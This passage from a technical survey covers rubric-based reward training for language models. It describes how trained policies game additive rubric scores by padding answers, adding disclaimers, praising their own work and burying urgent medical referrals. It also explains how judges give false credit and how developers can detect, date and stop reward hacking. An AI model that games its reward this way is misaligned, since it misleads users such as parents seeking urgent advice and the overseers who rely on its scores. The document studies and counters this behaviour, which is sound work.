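During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add "consult your doctor" to any answer, so this gain required no medical knowledge. The gain on criteria for specific assertions, which are harder to supply, was only 12.5 points.

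Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each answer. For each prompt, they compared answers from different stages of training, because comparisons between prompts would have been misleading: hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims was almost uncorrelated with presence scores (−0.01). So the policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, and little of the reward discouraged that.

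This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Presence scores, length and errors all change during the same training run, so they could rise together even if the balance of the rubric had no effect on them. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced (76.1% presence and 22.5% absence). This fits their account, but HealthBench's prompts also differ in other ways. Testing the account requires changing the criteria or their weights and training again.

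### Coverage and appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the problem with two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, which practicing clinicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These test whether the response makes the right decision for the particular user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

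The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO, using a weighted sum of separate verdicts as the reward. Over three runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness for the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Loss of medical knowledge alone doesn't explain the decline, since the 4B model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell only from 65.2% to 62.6%, and the 8B model's barely changed. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test.

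One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply. One requires the response to recommend care with suitable urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The other requires it to ask for the facts that determine whether this is an emergency, or to explain what to do in each likely case. The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, failed both. In an answer that long, a parent would have trouble finding whether to leave for the hospital. In another case, the trained policy's advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters.

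*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this behavior to additive scoring. If all weights are positive and the policy meets criterion *i* with probability *p_i*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion adds to the reward in proportion to its weight, regardless of the others, so points from easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. In the earlier GRPO example, response C missed the most important criterion and still tied with response B. Training can also improve the easy criteria more than the critical ones. Suppose a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink fluids have equal weights. Training might raise the policy's chance of including the reminder from 20% to 95%, but its chance of making the correct decision only from 40% to 50%. The reminder would then contribute 7.5 times as much to the gain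 in reward as the decision.

Real rubrics include points that are very easy to get. One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also warns that when the reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, a response can make up for failing essential criteria by meeting additional ones. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a sum ignores dependencies between criteria. For example, a response could earn credit for explaining how to take a drug that it should not have recommended.

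### Controls for length, KL penalty, judge and data

Additive scoring isn't the only possible cause, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* varied other parts of the training. The table gives averages over three runs for Qwen3-4B in medicine.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
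| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum plus one appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
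| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. Length could still be part of the cause, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained policy's. No additive run produced answers as short as the untrained policy's while keeping most of the gain in coverage, so the effect of shortening answers further is unknown.

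A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed most of the gain in coverage without restoring appropriateness. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 1.8 points above its starting value. The penalty helped mostly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

To check the judge, the team had other models score the same answers. Appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4 according to GPT-5.6-luna, and from 78.0 to 69.8 according to Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. The decline therefore isn't specific to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the scores in the table, but its size is much less certain, with estimates from 8 to 28 points. These checks also don't rule out the training judge's errors as a cause, because the team changed only the judge used for evaluation. As noted earlier, training greatly increased the share of physicians' criteria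 that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, so false credit during training may account for some of the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues' reversal is better evidence of a fault in the rubric, since the same panel judged with and without the rubric.

In the data control, fine-tuning on example answers that came with the training rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, so training on this material isn't harmful in itself. Each example was the best of six samples by rubric score, so mild selection with the rubric didn't cause the damage either. But the examples may have good qualities that no rubric mentions, and a policy can learn these by imitation, so the control can't show that the rubrics are complete enough to serve as a reward.

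### Missing criteria or additive scoring

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested two possible causes, missing criteria and additive scoring. Adding the missing criteria to the sum should help if their absence is the cause, while changing the formula should help even with the same criteria if the cause is additive scoring.

The team changed the formula by sorting the criteria into groups, without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, and every run with groups beat every run with the ordinary sum. A single overall rating from the judge raised it to 36.7, but this is a less clean test because the judge may supply missing criteria itself. For example, it can mark down a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions rambling.

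The team also kept the sum and added the criterion about scope and suitability from the answer-editing test, which raised appropriateness by 8.2 points to 34.2. Using an overall rating alone had raised it by 10.7 points, so each change recovered roughly a third of the loss. Using both raised it by 18.1 points to 44.1. That is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two changes seem to address mostly different parts of the problem. The policy still ended 10 points below where it started. The new criterion also closely resembles the physicians' consensus criteria, so its benefit on other measures of quality may be smaller.

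The two explanations also depend on each other. Compensation explains why a policy would collect easy points and neglect the hard decision, but neglect alone would leave its decisions about as good as before. For its answers to become worse than the untrained policy's, the material it adds must do harm, for example by hiding the decision, and the rubric must penalize that harm too little.

Ryu and colleagues tried the remedies that Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested, and the results seem to count against the missing-criteria explanation. They added two general criteria to each rubric, requiring that every part of the response be necessary and that every claim be correct. The trained policy's win rate against the untrained one rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%, although on HealthBench it rose from 7.1% to 18.5%. Increasing the weight of the existing absence criteria instead gave win rates of 8.5%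 and 6.3%, respectively.

But a general criterion can be right and still have little effect on the policy. Removing one of thirty unnecessary sentences from an answer doesn't change the verdict that some are unnecessary, and if every answer in a GRPO group fails the criterion, it has no effect on the update. A criterion can also have little effect because its weight is small. Rubrics in this dataset have about 26 criteria, so two more probably made up a small share of the reward, whereas the extra criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made up between a sixth and a third.

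Ryu and colleagues had much more success when they scored individual sentences. They defined precision as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined it with coverage through a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. The resulting policy won 68.0% of comparisons. Compensation between the scores doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because a simple average, which is additive, gave slightly higher precision than the harmonic mean (55.3% against 53.2%), and both beat the untrained policy's 46.6%. An additive reward can therefore discourage padding if it measures padding in enough detail and gives it enough weight. The average did reduce coverage from 32.5% to 26.2%, because the policy could make up for missing content with precision.

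Giving critical criteria more weight did not fix compensation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The team tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria marked critical, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. After these changes, the critical criteria would hold about 38% of the positive weight if the original weights were equal. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before.

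A criterion's weight may overstate its influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score when a response meets the criterion minus its average score when the response doesn't. The criterion's influence is its weight times this gain. Suppose a judge passes "mentions fluids" for 95% of responses that do and 5% of those that don't, a gain of 0.9. If it passes "states the referral clearly" for 70% of responses that do and 40% of those that don't, the gain is 0.3. At equal weights, the fluids criterion has three times the influence of the referral criterion, so the referral criterion needs triple the weight to match it.

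This could explain why the extra weight had so little effect, though nobody has tested it. Correcting the gains may not help either. When Fan and colleagues used true labels to equalize the gains for a Mistral-7B judge, the share of response groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on it.

### Differences between medicine, science, dialogue and writing

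Additive training doesn't make answers worse in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate Qwen3-4B policy for each of four domains and scored 200 answers from each on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared the trained and untrained policies' answers without a rubric.

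| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Untrained preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The preference figures leave out ties and pairs on which the judge's choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed. Leaving these out matters most where preferences were close. GPT-5.6-luna had no stable preference on 114 of 294 dialogue pairs, so its dialogue result is nearly even.

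On writing tasks, training improved the answers by every measure in the table. The reason is unclear, but the researchers suggest that policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it. Readers may also welcome extra detail more in a story than in medical advice.

In dialogue, the trained policy's appropriateness fell, mostly because of repetition and unhelpful material. Both judges still leaned toward it, apparently because its other improvements outweighed these problems.

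The science judges disagreed about the same trade-off. Training raised coverage on ResearchQA from 51.8 to 62.9. But among the trained answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed that judge's test for repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained policy's answers. In comparisons of whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the extra content despite the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. The longer answers might suit a researcher who wants a thorough survey better than a student with one question.

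The effect of the formula also varied by domain. In dialogue, replacing the sum with an overall rating recovered most of the lost appropriateness. In science, neither this nor grouping the original criteria recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. The answer-editing test showed that naming things doesn't raise the reward in science, but adding correct material that nobody requested still does. The science rubrics also had only about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, and they included negative weights. With only four domains, the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

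### Whether rubric-free judges are the right standard

"Rubric-free" judges don't see the training rubric, but the ones Mahmoud and colleagues used still had detailed instructions. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and mark an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions amount to a short shared rubric that puts much more emphasis on what to avoid. They are reasonable for medical advice, but a judge with other priorities could reach a different verdict.

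In Ryu and colleagues' results, win rates depended heavily on the instructions. They used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues for their main comparison, then repeated part of it with a different set. One policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's from 14.3% to 65.2%. They didn't repeat the comparison for the policy trained only for coverage, whose 3.1% win rate may also depend heavily on the instructions.

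*SoK* (2026), a survey of automated grading in law, reports that judges that compare whole answers are sensitive to the order and length of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues dealt with order by showing the judge every pair in both orders. Length is harder to correct for. Language-model judges commonly favor longer answers, which would have helped the trained policies. That bias makes the medical reversal more convincing and the trained policies' success in writing less convincing. But instructions that warn against padding could also make a judge penalize long answers too much.

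Agreement within a panel doesn't show that its judgment is correct. All three judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues found the trained medical answers more complete but worse overall, which could reflect a shared taste. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a procedure that clarified disputed parts of rubrics. It made language-model judges agree more with one another on one of three datasets. Their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change.

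Neither rubric scoring nor direct comparison consistently matches human judgments better. In one study that *SoK* describes, GPT-5.4 matched attorneys' rankings of legal answers better when it compared answers directly than when it scored them with a rubric. But *ResearchQA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that rubrics brought judges' preferences closer to experts' on scholarly questions. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, so no judge could have matched all of them.

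Goel and colleagues had judges choose between research plans that experts had also compared. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority 75.3% of the time. Always choosing the trained policy's plan would have done nearly as well, because the experts preferred it in 70% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.44.

The consensus criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are more likely to represent medical opinion because physicians wrote them, but a model still applied them. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure). It did worst on criteria about complex responses, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. That weakness matters because the trained policies write long answers.

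The evidence that training made answers worse is fairly strong for medicine, since both the physicians' criteria and rubric-free judges from several companies support this conclusion. But none of the three medical studies had physicians compare answers from before and after training. The closest human evidence comes from Goel and colleagues' experts, who preferred the trained policy's plans overall. Those plans had a length limit, though, so the experts never had to search through 10,000 characters for the advice they needed.

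## Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop

In the declines described above, the training reward kept rising as the answers got worse, so a developer needs other measurements to decide when to stop. The stopping step from an earlier run is a poor guide. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the step at which reward hacking became dominant in coding tasks varied substantially between training setups, and even between repeated runs. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts the median step for a new setup with an error of about 11%, but it was built for coding tasks rather than rubric-based rewards.

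A workable routine has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside about 300 prompts with rubrics for monitoring and a separate set for the final test. Neither set should overlap with the training prompts.
2. Every 20 to 25 training steps, save the policy, have it answer the monitoring prompts, and score the answers with both the training judge and a reference judge.
3. At the same checkpoints, record the self-internalization gap (explained below) and some cheap signs such as length and repeated phrases.
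4. If the reference score stops improving or a cheap sign jumps, read answers from that checkpoint next to earlier answers to the same prompts.
5. If the reference score falls by more than noise can explain, stop, go back to an earlier checkpoint, and find the cause before training further.

### Scoring every checkpoint with two judges

Overlap between monitoring and training prompts is easy to miss. Yang and colleagues built their science monitoring set from the 703 validation questions in ResearchQA, but 335 of these were also in their training data, so they reported results for the other 368. The same decline appeared in the full set but was slightly weaker.

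The reference judge is usually too expensive to supply the training reward. Yang and colleagues list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for their reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are 20 and 25 times the prices they list for their training judge, GPT-4o-mini, which are $0.15 and $0.60.

Occasional scoring is affordable even at that price. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the training judge graded roughly 53,000 responses every 25 steps. At the prices above, grading 300 responses with Claude costs about as much as grading 6,000 to 7,500 with GPT-4o-mini, so doing this every 25 steps would add 11% to 14% to the cost of judging. A panel of three such judges would add about three times as much.

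To see what the two scores can reveal, let *q*(*t*) be the true quality of the policy's answers at step *t*, and let each judge add its own error:

$$S_{\text{train}}(t) = q(t) + e_{\text{train}}(t), \qquad S_{\text{ref}}(t) = q(t) + e_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

Subtracting the reference score from the training score cancels out quality and leaves only *e*_train − *e*_ref. A 30-point difference could come from a lenient training judge, a strict reference judge or both, and it doesn't show whether the policy is getting better or worse. Yang and colleagues therefore decline to interpret the size of the gap. Among their smallest medical policies, leaving out some criteria at each step gave a slightly larger gap than training on the full rubric (50.7 points against 50.0), even though it also gave a higher reference score (18.0% against 16.3%).

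The direction of the curves is more informative. A constant error can't make the reference judge's score fall, so a falling reference score alongside a rising training score is a reason to stop. If both scores are rising but the training score rises faster, false credit is probably growing while the policy still improves, so the developer should investigate but doesn't need to stop yet.

The test is unreliable if the reference judge's error changes as the policy changes. If the judge lowers scores merely because answers have become formulaic, for example, the developer may stop a harmless run. It is worse if the judge also rewards the policy's new habit, because its score can then keep rising while quality falls, and the developer gets no warning. To check for both problems, people can grade perhaps 50 answers from an early checkpoint and 50 from a late one. If the reference judge is much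 stricter or more lenient than the human graders on the late answers only, its curve is misleading.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measurement that needs no judge. It compares how the policy answers when it can see the rubric with how it answers when it can't. For each of 300 test prompts, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write 10 answers. They then calculated how probable the policy considered each answer, once with the rubric in its instructions and once with only the user's prompt. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

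$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(y_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(y_{ij})\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *K* is the number of answers per prompt, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token of answer *y_ij*, either without the rubric (ℓ^prompt) or with it (ℓ^rubric). Both log-probabilities come from the policy at the current checkpoint.

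Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question includes a criterion for recommending acetaminophen as an alternative. With the rubric in its context, the policy recommends it, and the answer's average log-probability is −0.5 per token. Without the rubric, the same answer averages −0.9, because the policy wouldn't normally mention acetaminophen. The gap is −0.4, so each token is typically about two-thirds as likely without the rubric. If training teaches the policy to offer an alternative without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

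With its sign reversed, the gap is a per-token estimate of the KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, C)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where *C* is the rubric. The KL penalty in training compares the policy with an earlier model, whereas this divergence compares the policy with itself under two sets of instructions.

The gap is useful only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. The reference panel scored the medical answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the rubric in view, about twice the trained policy's highest score without it (0.379).

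In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two quantities that rise for most of a run will be strongly correlated. A harder test is whether they peak together. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or just before the final checkpoint. However, 100 steps is about a fifth of the medical run. With the strong judge, both the gap and the panel's score also peaked near the end, so any steadily rising measure would have passed the test there.

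The better evidence comes from runs with the weak judge, where the panel's score turned down before the end. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three sizes of medical policy:

| Policy size | Gap peaks at step | Panel score peaks at step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Stopping at the gap's peak would have given up at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's peak would have given up between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap was an excellent guide, but ignoring it would have lowered the panel's score only slightly in these runs. Ignoring it would matter far more in a run like Yang and colleagues' science run, which lost over 20 points after its peak, though they didn't measure the gap.

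The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric. If the rubric rewards long lists, the policy writes long lists when given the rubric, and the gap closes as the policy learns to write them without the rubric. This appears to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge, where the gap kept closing through the final checkpoint even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained policy's answers.

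### Cheap warning signs

Several other signs are very easy to record, and some are already in the training log. Most have not been tested as predictors of when quality will fall.

| Sign | How to record it | Evidence as a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average length, and the share of answers that reach the limit | Untested as a stopping signal; grows in good and bad runs |
| Number of claims | Have a model list the factual claims in a sample of answers | Untested; rises with length |
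| Repeated openings, headings or closings | Count the most common first and last sentences | Helps date hacking once the habit is known |
| Self-praise | Search for statements that the answer is complete or meets the requirements | Helps date hacking once the habit is known |
| Falling diversity | Entropy of the policy, averaged over many steps | Lower in runs that declined more, but compared only afterward |
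| Near-perfect training reward | Already in the log | Poor; also occurs in runs that decline less |

Growth in answer length is a reason to read the answers, but a fixed limit on that growth would be a poor stopping rule. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, answers to HealthBench prompts had grown by about half at step 225, from 2,067 to 3,126 characters, and the HealthBench score was 0.293. The score had reached 0.314 by step 375, so a developer who stopped at step 225 would have lost a fifth of the improvement. However, rubric-free judges preferred the original answers to the final ones, so the growth in length may have been a sign of a problem that the HealthBench score didn't capture.

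Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. A policy that writes every answer from the same template has low entropy. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, average entropy between steps 300 and 600 was 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 when they randomly left out criteria. Leaving out criteria also reduced the decline in quality. But the reference scores had already peaked near step 200, so these averages don't show that entropy would have given an early warning. Entropy can also fall in a successful run as the policy becomes more confident in good answers.

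A near-perfect training reward is an even weaker sign of quality. In Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter science runs, leaving out about half the criteria raised the reference score late in training by 7 points, but the training reward on the full rubric at that stage was almost the same (95.7%, compared with 94.8% when no criteria were left out).

### Dating the start of reward hacking

Knowing when a suspected habit began helps the developer choose which checkpoints to keep, because those from before then are the safest. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues date the onset with the rule outlined earlier, which uses the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the habit's share of top-scoring responses, defined as those with a biased reward of at least 0.99. The rule requires at least 20 such responses at a step and smooths both measurements over five steps. It then pairs each gap threshold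 (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) with each share threshold (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%) and finds the first step where both are reached. The onset is the most common of the 12 resulting steps, or the earliest if there is a tie. Using both measurements makes sense because many good medical answers end with a friendly closing, so a common phrase alone isn't evidence of hacking.

To check that people can recognize these habits, five of the researchers labeled 120 responses without knowing which step each came from. All five agreed on 85, and at least three agreed on every one. This shows the habits are visible, but it doesn't confirm exactly when they began.

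Ordinary developers don't have a clean reward. The closest substitute is the difference between the training and reference scores. Its size alone is uninformative, so it is measured as a change from its value at the start of the run. Nobody has tested the stopping rule in this form.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in an ordinary training log. Its input includes the step number, prompt, response, score and rubric, but not the clean reward or the added bias. It compares early and late responses, proposes which habit is earning reward, counts how often that habit appears, and narrows down when it became established. The best version used the Qwen3.5-plus model and cost about five cents per run.

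| Run | Onset by the rule | Range across thresholds | Agent's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

The agent was within 16 steps of the official onset in five runs. It was 82 steps late on the format bias, but that habit developed so gradually that the agent's estimate still fell within the range. A simpler monitor, which used the same model to examine 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, found nothing in three of the six runs. Many of these habits look harmless in a single answer and become suspicious only when they appear in many answers.

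These results don't show that the agent would work as an alarm. All six runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues had two runs without hacking that they could have included. The agent also read complete logs after training had ended, when the hacking was most obvious. With a different model, the agent dated the self-praise in the HealthBench run to within one step but described it as a formatting template, which would have led a developer who believed it to fix the wrong criterion.

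A developer can also apply the agent's search method by hand, by finding a suspicious habit in late answers, counting how often it appears at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and then looking more closely at the interval where it rises. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough to date the onset. An early version of the agent did this on the VerInstruct lexical run and put the onset at step 631, the final checkpoint, whereas the rule put it at step 116.

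### Choosing a checkpoint

Some published methods use the training judge to choose a checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, picks the checkpoint that the training judge scores highest on new examples. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the average training reward on the hardest recent examples. New or harder examples can show that a policy generalizes poorly beyond its training prompts, but they don't protect against the judge's mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training judge favored the last checkpoints even though it was scoring test prompts.

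A developer can complete the planned run and then choose the best checkpoint, or stop early if the score has not improved for a set number of evaluations. *Don't stop me now* (2026) calls the first method post-hoc selection and the second patience-based early stopping. Early stopping saves computation, but a chance dip in the score can end a run too soon. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose by only 0.004 in the first 50 steps. With slightly worse luck it would have fallen, and a rule that stops at the first drop would have ended the run before the policy had learned anything.

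The numbers in the next table are invented. They show every second evaluation from a run with 300 monitoring prompts.

| Step | Training judge | Reference judge | Self-internalization gap | Average words | Answers with the same opening heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.42 | 210 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.39 | −0.36 | 260 | 6% |
| 150 | 0.65 | 0.42 | −0.32 | 310 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.41 | −0.32 | 390 | 34% |
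| 250 | 0.78 | 0.37 | −0.35 | 520 | 71% |

Between steps 50 and 150, the difference between the two judges' scores grows from 0.14 to 0.23, but both are rising, so there is no reason to stop.

At step 200 the reference score is down by 0.01. If the change on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average change is 0.2/√300, or about 0.012, so a drop of 0.01 could easily be chance. The opening heading is more worrying, because the share of answers that use it has tripled. The developer should read some of these answers, then continue the run for another evaluation or two.

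The developer should stop the run at step 250. By then the reference score is 0.05 (about four standard errors) below its peak, the self-internalization gap has started to widen again, and most answers open with the same heading.

The training judge scores step 250 highest. The reference judge scores step 150 slightly above step 200, but the difference is too small to decide between them. Step 150 is the better choice because its answers are shorter and less repetitive, and the policy has had less time to learn the training judge's mistakes. Both judges' scores depend on the rubric, so before using that policy, the developer should have people or rubric-free judges compare its answers with the untrained policy's.

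Going back to step 150 doesn't explain what went wrong, and resuming from there with the same scorer would probably lead to the same habit again. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators that score their own work, similarly notes that a rising internal score and a falling external one show that training has failed, but not why. A good place to look for the cause is the criteria that the training judge has newly passed and the reference judge has rejected. If there are few of them, the rubric is more likely at fault than the judge.

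### Optimizing against the reference judge

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reference score is a form of best-of-*n* sampling over checkpoints instead of responses, so it begins to optimize against the reference judge.

The first is through random error. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 0.012. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 0.022 above the true value. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the choice as a decision made with limited data, and makes it final before measuring the chosen checkpoint on independent examples. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) does the same in reinforcement learning. It compared checkpoints every 25 steps on 150 examples, chose step 100, and only then ran the final test on 945 others.

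New prompts don't help with the second problem, the reference judge's consistent preferences. A judge that overrates confident answers will tend to choose the checkpoint with the most confident answers, then overrate that checkpoint again in the final test. Choosing among 20 checkpoints is much weaker optimization than hundreds of training steps, so the effect in a single run is probably small. But it can build up when a team reuses the same judge over many projects to choose learning rates, revise rubrics and compare checkpoints, because each choice favors whatever that judge overrates. The judge's scores then become less useful as an independent check. For the final test, the developer needs people or a judge from another model family that played no part in those choices.

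## Making the reward harder to exploit

Going back to an earlier checkpoint restores the policy but leaves the scorer unchanged, so the next run can exploit the same fault. The right repair depends on the fault. A stronger judge won't stop padding if the rubric rewards it, and better criteria are of limited use if the judge credits responses for things they don't contain. Nearly all the evidence comes from small models, often with one training run per setting, so the direction of most effects is more reliable than their magnitude.

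### Requiring evidence for each credit

The obvious way to reduce a judge's errors is to use a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge made the final gain on HealthBench about 60% larger. A stronger judge also works with existing rubrics, so it is easy to reuse. The main drawback is cost, since the judge has to grade every response in training.

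Even a fairly strong judge may credit missing content, as the deletion test showed. MetaRubric, the method that Fan and Yoon propose, therefore has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion:

- Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfills the requirement.
- Coverage measures whether the required information or action is in the response at all.
- Support measures whether the response and the permitted sources back it up.

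The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{sat}},\, u_{\text{cov}},\, u_{\text{sup}})$$

Suppose a criterion requires telling the user to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen, but the response says only that ibuprofen "may not be ideal" with lisinopril. A lenient judge might give 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.8 for support. If it gives 0.1 for coverage, the credit is 0.1, the lowest of the three scores, whereas their average would be 0.6. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because a response can cover the dose but state it incorrectly.

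MetaRubric then adjusts the score for the whole response:

$$R = \min(S,\, U)\,\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

Here *S* is the weighted rubric score, *U* measures how well the evidence supports the response's claims overall, and *Q* is the response's lowest score among relevance, coherence and concision. A response with *S* = 0.8, *U* = 0.9 and *Q* = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.6. Even at *Q* = 0 it would keep half of its score, so padding can still raise the reward if it more than doubles the rubric score.

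All these scores come from the same judge, and a misleading answer could raise several of them at once. Fan and Yoon therefore add a second reward that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. For the bicarbonate question, it might choose among four doses. Fan and Yoon keep only questions the small model can't answer without the response. They also pair each training prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so that a generic answer is less likely to satisfy both rubrics.

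Qwen3-8B scored 10.34 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard when trained with MetaRubric, compared with 7.15 when trained with GRPO and a fixed judge. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, it scored 76.8% with MetaRubric and 70.0% with GRPO. The PubMedQA result doesn't rely on a judge, but it is limited evidence for MetaRubric because DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO, scored 76.6% and 76.4% without it.

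The evidence checks also contributed less than the rest of the method, which revises the rubric during training. Removing the checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.22 points. Keeping the checks but freezing the rubric lowered it by 3.17 points, to about 9.9, below ordinary GRPO's 10.56. Each setting was run only once, so the difference between 9.9 and 10.56 could be chance, but the result gives no reason to think the checks are enough on their own.

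A developer can reuse the three questions with any rubric, but they make the judgment for each criterion longer. The multiple-choice questions and altered prompts are harder to reuse because they have to be written for each task.

### Repairing the rubric before training

When a developer knows how a model exploits the reward, the simplest fix is to add a criterion that penalizes that behavior. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, RIFL, the training method in the *AdvancedIF* paper on instruction following (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. Someone has to write these criteria, but they can apply across subjects. A penalty for self-praise, for example, is as useful in medicine as in tax advice.

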